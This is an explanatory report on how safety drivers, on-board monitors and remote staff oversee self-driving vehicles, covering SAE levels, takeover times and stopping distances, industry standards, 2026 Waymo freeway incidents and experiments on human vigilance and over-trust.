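# Safety drivers and remote human monitoring of self-driving vehicles: what each arrangement guarantees and how well it works

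## Who drives, who watches and who can step in

Self-driving cars and trucks run on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all of the driving while it is engaged. Companies that put these vehicles on public roads also employ people to assist them. A trained person may sit in the driving seat, ready to take over, or an employee may ride in the passenger seat with little more than a stop button. Others work in remote centres, where they respond to queries from the software, watch the vehicles, or in some cases drive them over a mobile network. These arrangements differ in who has to notice a danger and what that person can do about it, and they are hard to tell apart from outside the vehicle.

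### One lane closure, five arrangements

Suppose a car driving itself at 65 miles per hour on a freeway approaches roadworks. Cones close the right-hand lane, but traffic has knocked some of them flat, and the lane looks open through the gap.

Seven robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three more entered a closed work zone on a Californian freeway on 5 November, and that Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

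When the automated driving system (ADS) detects a problem, it can slow down, stop and request advice, but it sends no request if it mistakes a gap for an open lane. Waymo's cars have had this fault. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, Waymo gave two reasons why its cars might drive into freeway work zones at speed: the software put too much weight on avoiding other hazards, or it failed to recognise the work zone.

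A safety driver is a trained person who sits in the driving seat and watches the road the whole time. The driver can see obstacles such as traffic cones even if the automated driving system (ADS) has missed or misidentified them, and can use the ordinary wheel and pedals to brake or steer into the next lane. This works only if the driver is paying attention. At 65 miles per hour the car travels 29 metres every second, so it covers some distance while the driver notices a problem, decides what to do and moves to brake or steer.

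An on-board monitor can see the same cones as a safety driver but cannot steer around them, and typically has only a button that stops the car. Pressing it early stops the car before the cones, but if the monitor presses it late, the car may stop in a lane open to traffic or among the road crew's machines, and the monitor cannot then move it somewhere safer. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, builds its cars without a steering wheel (Tech Brew, 2025), so an employee riding in one could not act as a conventional safety driver.

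With remote assistance, a remote agent gets involved only when the car sends a request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents do not watch vehicles continuously and that the ADS may use or reject their advice. At the lane closure, an agent would look at the scene and reply that the right lane is shut, and the ADS would then plan and carry out the merge itself. If the ADS had mistaken the gap for a lane, no agent would have known. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43, too few to assign one to each car.

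Remote supervision would cover that case, at least in principle. A remote supervisor watches one or more vehicles continuously and must notice trouble without being alerted. But the supervisor has to spot some flattened cones on a video feed, possibly while watching other feeds, and the response still has to travel back to the car. The supervisor's options vary by system and may be limited to telling the car to stop.

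In remote driving, a distant person does some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating. It is better suited to moving a car that has already stopped, such as easing it around traffic cones, than to handling the emergency itself. Tesla told the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff may drive at up to 10 miles per hour (*Remote Back Seat Operators*). Speed matters because of latency, the delay in carrying video or commands. During a 300-millisecond delay, a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles per hour and nearly 9 metres at 65.

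| Arrangement | Who drives | Who must notice the danger | Controls the person has | How fast the person can act | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The ADS, until the person takes over | The safety driver, at all times | Wheel and pedals | Fastest of the five when attentive; no network in between | The ADS carries on, rightly or wrongly |
| On-board monitor | The ADS | The monitor, as well as the ADS | A stop button or similar | Quick to press, but the car still needs room to stop | The ADS carries on |
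| Remote assistance | The ADS | The ADS, which must recognise that it needs help | Answers, approvals and suggestions | Median one-way latency of about 150 ms (US centres) or 250 ms (abroad) at Waymo, plus the time to read the scene and reply | The car proceeds on its own judgement, waits, or brings itself to a safe stop |
| Remote supervision | The ADS | The remote supervisor, unprompted, as well as the ADS | Varies; may be only a stop command | Latency in both directions, plus the time to notice the right vehicle | The ADS carries on |
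| Remote driving | The remote person, for some or all of the task | The remote driver, through video | Steering, brake and accelerator over the network | Latency in both directions, plus ordinary reaction time | The car must detect the missing input and stop itself |

Companies combine these arrangements. A test car with a safety driver may also have a remote assistance team, and a car that remote staff normally only advise may have a remote driving mode for moving it out of the way.

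### The driving task and the SAE levels

Engineers call the moment-to-moment work of driving the dynamic driving task. It consists of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens there. It does not include choosing a destination or a route. Motional, a robotaxi company backed by Hyundai, can therefore maintain that its remote staff never drive, even though they may tell a car to avoid a particular road. Its chief executive gave that example in CNA's *Hyundai-backed Motional launches driverless robotaxis on Uber in Las Vegas*.

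The fallback is whoever or whatever must act when the ADS fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. Often the right action is to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, such as being parked on the shoulder. Several companies told Senator Edward J. Markey's office that their cars often do this if the cars cannot reach remote staff in time. Stopping still carries some risk, even if it is less than the risk of continuing. Roadworks may have closed the shoulder, and a car that stops in a traffic lane obstructs the vehicles behind it.

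SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, by how they divide driving, watching and stepping in between person and machine. Three of these levels are relevant here.

At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, but the person must watch the road and respond to it, so they do part of the driving throughout. Tesla sells private owners a Level 2 package called Full Self-Driving. It requires constant human supervision, and under SAE's terminology, it is not an automated driving system (ADS).

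At Level 3, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person is the fallback and may look away from the road, but must stay ready to take over when the system requests it. California's lawmakers treat Level 3 as requiring a human operator, and one company has a permit to deploy such a vehicle there, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee.

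At Level 4 the ADS performs both the driving task and the fallback, but still only in the places and conditions its makers have chosen. Nobody on board has to watch or be ready to take over. Robotaxi companies aim for this level.

The levels describe what engineers intend a system to do, so a Level 4 prototype being tested with a safety driver is still a Level 4 system. Its safety driver nevertheless has to be more vigilant than the user of a finished Level 3 car, who waits for a request to take over. The safety driver cannot count on such a request, because the test is partly meant to find out when the system fails without detecting it.

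Whether a trip is supervised or driverless therefore depends on who must respond, not on the level alone. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that after the freeway incidents in November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways, and that Waymo said it would keep testing there with safety drivers, whom it calls "autonomous specialists", behind the wheel. Its service on ordinary streets continued with nobody in the driver's seat. A car with the same sensors and software may thus be supervised on the freeway, where a person must catch its mistakes, and driverless on ordinary streets, where the ADS must catch them itself.

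Driverless operation means automated driving with neither a safety driver nor an on-board monitor. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) uses the term "rider-only" when there are passengers. Remote assistance does not make such a trip supervised, since the agent has no duty to notice anything until a request arrives. Under remote supervision, the front seats may be empty, but the operator still relies on a person to spot danger, so an account of how well the ADS drives "alone" should mention that person.

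### Three kinds of guarantee

People who call one of these arrangements safe may be relying on the company's claims about its design, a legal duty, or a measured effect on crashes. The difference matters because any one of these can hold when the others do not.

Waymo's statement that its ADS can reject an agent's advice is a design claim, meaning a company's account of how its system works. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) gave a similar assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous guidance. The office contrasted this with a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent had supplied incorrect information. One incident is little evidence of how often advice goes wrong, but it shows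 that, as with the lane closure, the ability to reject bad advice is only useful if the ADS can recognise the advice as bad.

Regulators and legislators set the legal duties. Under rules the California DMV approved in April 2026, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver and then without one before it may apply to deploy its vehicles. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) gives the minimum for each phase as 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. The rules also set standards for remote operations staff, Sierra Daily News reports. Such rules assign duties and let the regulator act on breaches, but they cannot guarantee that the software will comply. According to the DMV, Waymo's November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after the company had taken corrective action over the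 incidents in May.

Measuring an arrangement's effect on crashes requires comparing crashes per mile with and without it, on similar roads. Raw totals are misleading because they also depend on how much the cars drive. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, but the newspaper's own analysis of federal data showed a falling crash rate per million miles. That rate reflects the combined effect of the software, the choice of roads and the remote staff. Isolating the remote staff's contribution would require knowing how often they stepped in and what would have happened otherwise, but all seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their remote staff intervene.

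### Deployment in late 2026

Waymo runs by far the largest driverless service in the United States. In February 2026 it reported having 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides a week. A June recall notice from NHTSA (2026) covered 3,871 Waymo systems. DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026) put the fleet at 4,000 by October and reported a plan to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027. Ramirez's *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* adds an interim target of 8,000 for the end of 2026. On 2 December, The Straits Times' *Uber, Hyundai-backed Motional remove safety drivers from Vegas robotaxis* still put the fleet at 4,000, across 15 US cities. Unless that figure was out of date, Waymo was going to miss the interim target by a wide margin.

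Motional took the safety drivers out of its Las Vegas robotaxis on the same day. Uber had offered rides in these cars since March with a person behind the wheel. CNA reports that the driverless service started with fewer than a dozen vehicles and no trips to the airport or on highways. It began later than the two companies had hoped. When they first launched in the city in December 2022, they hoped to offer the public a fully driverless service in 2023, according to Reuters' *Uber, Motional launch robotaxi service in Las Vegas*.

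Nuro, which supplies self-driving software, announced on 24 November that it had begun driverless tests with Uber and the carmaker Lucid. Engadget's *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* reports that the tests are in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, and that the partners had been testing with a driver behind the wheel since December 2025. Employees will be the first passengers. The partners had hoped to carry customers before the end of 2026 but now expect to start in the first quarter of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026).

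Many automated cars still carry a person whose job is to intervene. Infobae's *Uber empezó a probar robotaxis sin nadie al volante* (2026) confirms that Uber and Nuro were testing in Houston with a human operator at the wheel. Waymo also puts a person on board when it introduces a new vehicle. In July, Waymo (2026) described its growing fleet of Hyundai Ioniq 5 cars as driving autonomously with a specialist present. According to the Assembly committee, 36 companies held permits to test with a driver in California in 2026, and only six had received permits to test without one. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to 30 November 2025, slightly more than half of them with a driver on board.

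## How a safety driver takes over, and how much time that leaves

To prevent a crash, a safety driver must watch the road and the system, notice that the car is going wrong, judge whether the automated driving system (ADS) will correct the problem, brake or steer, and steady the car, all before it reaches the hazard. Takeover time runs from when intervention becomes necessary, or the car signals for it, to the driver's first effective press of the brake or turn of the wheel. It includes noticing the problem and judging whether the ADS will correct it, which can take longer than moving a foot to the pedal.

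### An intervention, step by step

Suppose a test car is driving itself along a city street at 35 miles per hour, and a delivery van has stopped in its lane 100 metres ahead.

The safety driver has to watch both the street and the display that shows whether the ADS is engaged. A driver who wrongly believes it is engaged may wait for the car to brake on its own. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), a voluntary industry guide, makes recognizing whether the ADS is engaged part of classroom training.

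The van is in plain view, but the driver must also notice that the car has not begun to slow down, which requires some idea of when it normally would. Drivers develop this sense over weeks with the same software, and an update can make it wrong overnight. The consortium recommends briefing crews at least daily on software changes and known limitations.

Next the driver has to judge whether the ADS will handle the problem. It may have detected the van and be about to change lanes. A driver who takes over at every doubtful moment will cut short many useful test runs and sometimes brake unnecessarily in front of other traffic. Waiting gives the ADS a chance to respond, but at 35 miles per hour the vehicle travels nearly 16 metres every second.

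The safety driver can normally override the ADS by pressing the brake or turning the wheel, but the override itself can fail. The British standards body's specification *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (BSI, 2026) covers evidence that these overrides work well enough to count as a safety measure, including in an emergency.

The intervention continues after the driver first touches the brake, because the driver now has the whole driving task at once, including the lane position and the traffic behind, which the ADS was handling a second earlier. Hard braking may avoid a van ahead but cause the following car to hit the test car from behind, and a swerve may put the test car in front of a cyclist.

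### Silent errors and takeover requests

The ADS can warn the driver of some failures, such as a sensor that stops working, by sounding a tone, flashing a light or vibrating the seat to request a takeover. The driver then knows that something is wrong and doesn't have to decide whether to intervene. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023), the British government's guidance on trials, recommends that the system give enough notice for the driver to resume control. If nobody responds, the car should reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop, as far as is reasonably possible.

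None of this helps when the ADS makes an error it doesn't detect, such as mistaking a gap between cones for an open lane. The driver then has to recognise the error from the car's behaviour, which at first looks exactly like correct driving. A car that will brake late for the van and a car that will not brake at all behave the same way until the point where braking should have started.

When the car gives no warning, the starting point for takeover time is also less clear. A takeover request has a time stamp, so an engineer can measure how long the driver took to respond. After a silent error, someone has to decide when the driver could first have known about it, and choosing a later moment makes the driver look faster. Studies that use warnings don't measure how quickly a safety driver catches an unannounced mistake.

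The British code requires the safety driver to monitor both the traffic and the vehicle's systems, and to be ready to resume control without a takeover demand. This makes it clear that the driver must catch errors the vehicle doesn't signal, but it gives the driver no extra time to do so.

### The distance a takeover uses

At 35 miles per hour, a car covers 15.6 metres every second. If the safety driver takes 2.5 seconds to take over, the car travels 39 metres before the brakes come on. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, takes about 17.5 metres more, so the car needs almost 57 metres in all. The speed, takeover time and deceleration are illustrative. Braking distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, so it grows quickly on faster roads.

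The table gives the total distance to a stop for three speeds and three takeover times, with the same braking.

| Speed | Takeover in 1 second | Takeover in 2.5 seconds | Takeover in 4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20 m | 37 m | 54 m |
| 35 mph | 33 m | 57 m | 80 m |
| 65 mph | 89 m | 133 m | 177 m |

A short delay in braking can cause a crash or make it much more severe. Suppose the delivery van is 50 metres away when the driver can first tell that the car won't slow down. A driver who starts braking 2 seconds later stops about a metre short of the van. One who takes 2.5 seconds hits it at just over 21 miles per hour, and one who takes 3.2 seconds hits it at the full 35 miles per hour.

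Steering around an obstacle sometimes takes less distance than braking to a stop. Moving three metres sideways takes about 1.7 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. At 65 miles per hour, the car travels 50 metres in that time but needs 60 metres to stop. At 35 miles per hour, it travels 27 metres during the swerve but can stop in 17.5. On a freeway, a driver with a steering wheel may therefore be able to avoid a collision that braking alone would not prevent, provided the next lane is empty.

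Some errors leave a safety driver too little time to respond. If the car suddenly steers towards a cyclist two metres away, it may hit the cyclist before even an alert person can react. A safety driver can guard against this only by anticipating it, for example by taking over before the car passes the cyclist.

### A simple model of the risk

The safety of a test car depends on the software and the person together. A simple model puts it like this:

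crash rate = (rate of dangerous ADS errors × probability that the driver fails to correct one) + rate of crashes caused by interventions

A dangerous error here means one that would lead to a crash if nobody corrected it. The model leaves out crashes that neither the ADS nor the driver caused, such as another car running into the test car at a red light.

If an ADS makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its safety driver misses 1 in 100 of them, there will be one crash every 100,000 miles, leaving aside crashes caused by interventions. If engineers improve the software until it makes one such error every 10,000 miles, but the driver, with far less to do, starts missing 1 in 10, there will still be one crash every 100,000 miles, and the public will be no safer. If the driver starts missing 1 in 5, the improved software will produce twice as many crashes as the old.

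Takeovers also cause crashes. If a driver takes over once every 100 miles and one takeover in 10,000 causes a collision, takeovers add one crash per million miles, a tenth of the total in the example above. A company can lower the chance of a missed error by telling its drivers to take over earlier, but this will lead to more unnecessary takeovers and more collisions caused by them.

The average chance that the driver misses an error can also be misleading. Suppose 90% of errors develop slowly and the driver misses 1 in 1,000 of them, while the other 10% are sudden and the driver misses 1 in 10. The driver then misses about 1 error in 90 overall, but the sudden errors cause more than 90% of the crashes, so more practice with slow errors would hardly change the total.

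A test fleet's crash record therefore does not show how well its software drives, since a low crash rate could come from a good ADS or from a poor one with excellent safety drivers. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), all at Waymo, discuss earlier research in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash*. They warn that crash rates from tests with a person in the driving seat do not necessarily reflect driverless operation, because that person could take control before a crash.

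### Koopman and Osyk's safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Koopman and Osyk (2019) outline one for test cars with human supervisors in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They treat the supervisor and the ADS as one system, whose failure rate includes the rate of ADS failures multiplied by the share of those failures that the supervisor doesn't deal with.

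Their argument needs evidence for three claims. The supervisor must be alert and able to respond in time. The response must also be adequate, since a driver can react promptly but steer the wrong way. Finally, the type and rate of ADS failures must be ones that a person can supervise.

Koopman and Osyk argue that supervision gets harder as the software improves. When the software makes a mistake every few minutes, the driver stays busy, and the main dangers are a clumsy response and tiredness. Similarly, Brad Templeton writes in *Safety Drivers for Robocars* that drivers have to adjust ordinary cruise control so often that they stay alert and rarely forget to brake when traffic slows. When mistakes become rare, the driver's attention is likely to drift, as laboratory studies of monitoring also suggest, but the mistakes may still be frequent enough to hurt people. The danger falls again only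 when the ADS by itself is nearly as safe as an ordinary driver, or when it detects nearly all of its own failures and gives good warning of them.

On this view, when a company's cars begin to go weeks without trouble, the company should supervise its drivers more closely rather than less, and it should revise the safety case as the failure rate changes. The argument is persuasive, but measurements are still needed to establish where the dangerous middle period begins and how much attention drivers lose.

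Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told a US House subcommittee that average drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles, and that this average includes people who are drunk or distracted (Koopman, 2023, *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*). If a prototype would cause a death every million miles on its own, its safety drivers would have to prevent 99 of every 100 such deaths to match that average.

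Showing that drivers are this reliable takes a lot of evidence. If a company's drivers correct 300 dangerous errors in a row, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that they miss fewer than about 1 in 100. At one error every 10,000 miles, collecting 300 takes 3 million miles, and the software will have changed many times by then. The company can produce errors faster on a test track, but drivers there expect them.

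### What the standards ask of companies

SAE International first published its guidance on road testing, J3018, in 2015. According to Gardner Web's *SAE updates standards for AV test drivers*, the first version largely ignored backup drivers. These drivers came under more scrutiny after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and SAE revised the guidance the next year. The December 2020 edition, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, includes material from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium and applies to prototypes at Levels 3 to 5.

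The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends hiring safety drivers who have at least three years' driving experience and no serious moving violations in the past three years, and who pass a drug test, a criminal background check and a basic driving assessment. It also advises interviewers to look for people who are interested in the technology but expect it to fail. Britain's Department for Transport requires safety drivers to hold a licence for the relevant type of vehicle and strongly recommends several years' experience of driving one.

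Training starts in a classroom and moves to a closed course, where recruits practise emergency manoeuvres before they supervise an ADS. Instructors then put the car into situations it cannot handle, or degrade some of its functions, so that the trainee has to step in. The consortium says nobody should do this "fault injection" on public roads. Trainees must pass written and practical tests before going out in traffic under supervision. SAE International adds that novices should work alongside experienced testers to learn the right reactions. Since drivers seldom use these emergency skills on the road, the consortium also recommends refresher sessions on the closed course.

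For early-stage testing, the consortium recommends at least two people in the car. The driver watches the road while a co-driver takes notes and monitors the system, and either may speak up about a problem. The co-driver should reduce the number of missed errors, but a co-driver without pedals can only warn the driver, who then has to understand the warning and react. The recommendation covers early tests, when mistakes are common and the driver is likely to be alert. Koopman and Osyk argue that supervision becomes harder as mistakes become rarer, which may be just when a company removes the co-driver.

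The consortium's baseline is a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving. It tells companies to set a maximum working day but gives no figure, because it found no definitive research on shift limits for test drivers. Instead it points to American limits in other kinds of transport, such as 11 hours of driving for lorry drivers with cargo and eight or nine hours of flying for pilots. These may be poor guides, since driving a lorry keeps a person more occupied than watching one drive itself. The British code asks for procedures against fatigue, suggests limits on daily and continuous duty, and recommends considering a back-up driver.

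The driver may not use a phone or headphones, eat, or have conversations unrelated to safety. The consortium also recommends a system that monitors the driver, with either immediate alerts, for example when the driver looks away from the road, or periodic reviews of the recordings. Only the alerts can bring a driver's eyes back to the road before the car reaches a hazard, since the reviews happen after the drive.

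The guidance is less exact about when to intervene. The consortium trains drivers to recognise the system's limits and take control before the situation becomes unsafe, but gives no distance or time at which they must act. BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling*, a British guide to the job, covers criteria for aborting a test and the points at which control passes between person and system. A company could turn such guidance into a rule, for example that the driver brakes whenever the car is travelling at 35 miles per hour, is within 60 metres of a stopped vehicle and has not begun to slow. This would shorten the takeover by leaving the driver less to judge, but it would also end some tests that would have gone well.

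These documents are mostly guidance. Koopman urged Congress in 2023 to make J3018 and several other industry standards compulsory. The British code creates no new legal duties, but failure to follow it may count against a company in court. The Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019) lists a revision of 24 June 2026, made to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements".

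The consortium gives the driver only one job while the automated driving system is driving, which is to keep the car operating safely. That does not make the driver at fault for every crash, least of all one that began when the car was two metres from a cyclist. Koopman warned legislators against blaming human drivers for crashes caused by faults in the technology.

### People with fewer controls

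SAE defines an in-vehicle test driver as someone who can use the brake, accelerator, steering and gear selector. Several companies have put people in or near their cars who lack some or all of these controls.

| Person | Controls | Errors the person can still stop | Errors the person cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Steering, brake, accelerator and gears | Missed obstacles, drifting out of lane, needless stops | Errors that leave less time than a takeover needs |
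| Tesla monitor in the passenger seat | Kill switch | Driving on towards a visible obstacle or a red light | Errors that need steering or acceleration |
| Shuttle attendant | Emergency stop; on some models a hand-held controller | Slow approach towards a person or object | Sudden errors at close range; failure to get out of another vehicle's way in time |
| Person in a following car | None in the test car, unless it accepts a remote stop command | Slowly developing trouble, if a stop command is available | Most sudden errors |

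Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with employees on board as safety monitors. TechSpot reported later that year that the monitors had a kill switch to override the system if the car failed to respond properly, and that Tesla described the cars as under "active human supervision". A monitor who sees a delivery van ahead in time can stop the car before it hits the van. But if the car drifts into the oncoming lane, stopping leaves it facing oncoming traffic. The switch also cannot correct a needless stop, because the monitor cannot drive the car away.

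What a kill switch can guarantee depends partly on how the car stops after someone presses it. A monitor with a finger on the switch may react sooner than a safety driver whose foot is on the floor, but gentle braking can cancel out that advantage. If the monitor reacts in one second and the car then slows at a gentle 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 56 metres to stop from 35 miles per hour. That is almost exactly the distance it needs with a safety driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard.

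A stop button is much more useful at low speed, so the button suits shuttles better than ordinary cars. At 15 miles per hour, a vehicle that brakes hard after a 2.5-second delay still stops in about 20 metres. The attendant also has more time to see a problem coming. Some shuttles have a hand-held controller that lets the attendant drive around an obstacle, but it helps in an emergency only if the attendant is already holding it. The 2023 British code allowed a person to have only an emergency stop if the vehicle was away from public roads and limited to 15 miles per hour.

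People in a following car are worse placed to take over. Two seconds behind a test car at 35 miles per hour, they are 31 metres back, and the test car may block their view of whatever it is about to hit. They also have no pedals connected to it. If they can send a stop command by radio, they are effectively remote supervisors at short range, and the delay in the radio link adds to their takeover time. If they can only talk to someone on board, that person has to hear the warning and then act on it. A following car can still shield a stopped test car from traffic behind, and its crew can quickly reach a vehicle that is stuck.

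The British code allows a safety operator to be outside the vehicle only if they have the means to resume control of it. Someone in a following car who could only radio the passengers would not qualify. J3018 does not cover remote test drivers, because SAE International judged in 2020 that too little was known about remote testing to offer even preliminary guidance.

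## Why people monitor automation badly: the experiments

Experiments have found four problems that make even a good safety driver more likely to leave a dangerous error uncorrected. Drivers' attention fades during a long watch, they come to trust software that rarely fails, they lose track of whether they or the car is in control, and they can be slow or clumsy when they take over. A remedy for one problem, such as a camera that checks where the driver is looking, may not help with the others.

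### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. They were extensively trained and had good reason to care, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a test that began the field of vigilance research.

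In Mackworth's clock test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in single steps and had to report its occasional double steps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on tank crews and similar teams. Many later experiments with other tasks found the same decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

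People may miss more signals even though they see as well as before. Signal detection theory separates a watcher's sensitivity, or ability to tell a signal from the background, from the watcher's criterion, which is how much evidence they want before they respond. If H is the share of signals the watcher reports and F is the share of harmless events they report by mistake, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

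where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. The National Academies chapter explains that sensitivity often holds steady during a watch while the criterion rises, perhaps because people learn how rare the signals are. Sensitivity itself seems to fall only in very demanding tasks.

Suppose a safety driver catches 90% of dangerous errors and takes over needlessly in 10% of harmless situations that look doubtful. An update then makes errors ten times rarer. A driver who weighs the evidence perfectly, and minds needless takeovers as much as before, should now require evidence about ten times as strong before taking over. If the driver's ability to tell errors from harmless situations hasn't changed, needless takeovers fall to about 1.5% of those harmless situations, but the driver misses 35% of errors instead of 10%. These figures are illustrative, but an alert driver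 can miss a larger share of errors simply by adjusting to better software.

In driving, the decline may involve more than a change of criterion. Greenlee and colleagues had drivers press a button whenever they saw a hazard during 40 minutes in a simulator. According to the summary in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), people supervising a Level 2 system did about as well overall as people who were driving, but their performance fell more steeply over time. They raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless events, which suggests a loss of sensitivity. Lee and colleagues object that pressing a button differs from braking or steering.

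### Trust after a long run without errors

A driver can look straight at a hazard and still not act, because the car has dealt with everything so far. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues studied this with 106 drivers in three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another vehicle. That vehicle then pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag.

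Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the drivers had been explicitly told about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true rate for such drivers could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations, concluding that they saw the object but did not understand that they had to act.

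The 28% figure is strong evidence that watching the road with both hands on the wheel does not ensure that a driver will intervene. The experimenters staged a conflict that required the driver to act, so the figure is not an estimate of how often drivers miss errors on the road.

Over-trust can also develop over weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, describes a four-week trial in which 29 people drove cars with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system. In two of the three groups, drivers were more likely to be distracted or drive hands-free with the system on in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group had high levels of these behaviors throughout. Each group had ten or fewer drivers, too few to show how quickly such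 habits normally form, and distraction does not always lead to a missed error.

### Confusion about who is in control

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about whether the person or the automation is driving. A driver who thinks the system is on when it is off may leave nobody steering. A driver may also believe they have taken over when the system is still driving.

The driver's own movements can cause the confusion, because on many cars a push on the wheel switches the automation off. Tesla owners who use Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta describe this in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*. One found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel, a check meant to keep drivers attentive, without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

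George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared two ways of sharing the steering. In a simulator at Delft University of Technology, 24 people overtook slower traffic at 50 kilometres per hour on a two-lane road. In every automated trial, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. Only the driver could prevent a collision and, with no pedals to use, had to do so by steering.

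In one version, the driver gained full control by turning the wheel with a torque of more than 0.2 newton-metres. If the torque stayed below that level for more than a second, the software gradually took control back. A driver who made a correction and then relaxed could return control to the software unintentionally. In the other version, the driver and the software applied force to the wheel at the same time, so the driver had to push against the software to correct it.

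The more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the drivers felt the car understood them. Drivers also said resistance from the wheel made them feel less in control. George and colleagues call their evidence preliminary because the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and came from the university. The researchers deliberately left out the warnings that a more advanced system would give. Their study measured how much control people felt they had, so it cannot show how often a driver is wrong about who is driving.

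### Slow and clumsy takeovers

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times for different groups and conditions, and the mean of these was 2.72 seconds. The mean was 2.14 seconds for Level 2 systems, which a person must supervise, and 2.80 seconds for Level 3 and above, where people may stop watching the road.

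In the earlier example, a car doing 35 miles per hour is 50 metres behind a van. A driver who reacts in the average time for Level 2 would hit the van at about 8 miles per hour, and one who takes a second longer would hit it at 34.

The studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed also compared takeover times under different conditions.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
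| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Other traffic present | 0.49 seconds slower |
| Looking at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |
| Car requests a takeover, compared with no request | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 second faster |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation each come from five or fewer studies.

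These results are a poor guide to how quickly a safety driver catches a silent error. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions in which the car gave no takeover request. Those averages were slightly shorter than the rest, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75, but the comparison mixes studies with different hazards and instructions. In studies that tested drivers both with and without a request, drivers were slower without one, as the table shows. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues also left out drowsiness and the length of the automated drive, because many papers did not report them, so the analysis cannot show how a long shift affects takeover time.

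Two of the analysts, Martens and Zhang, warn in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that average takeover times hide drivers who take much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. The slow drivers matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average takeover times also had more variation between drivers (correlation 0.82). A condition that adds a second to the average may therefore add more than a second for the slowest drivers.

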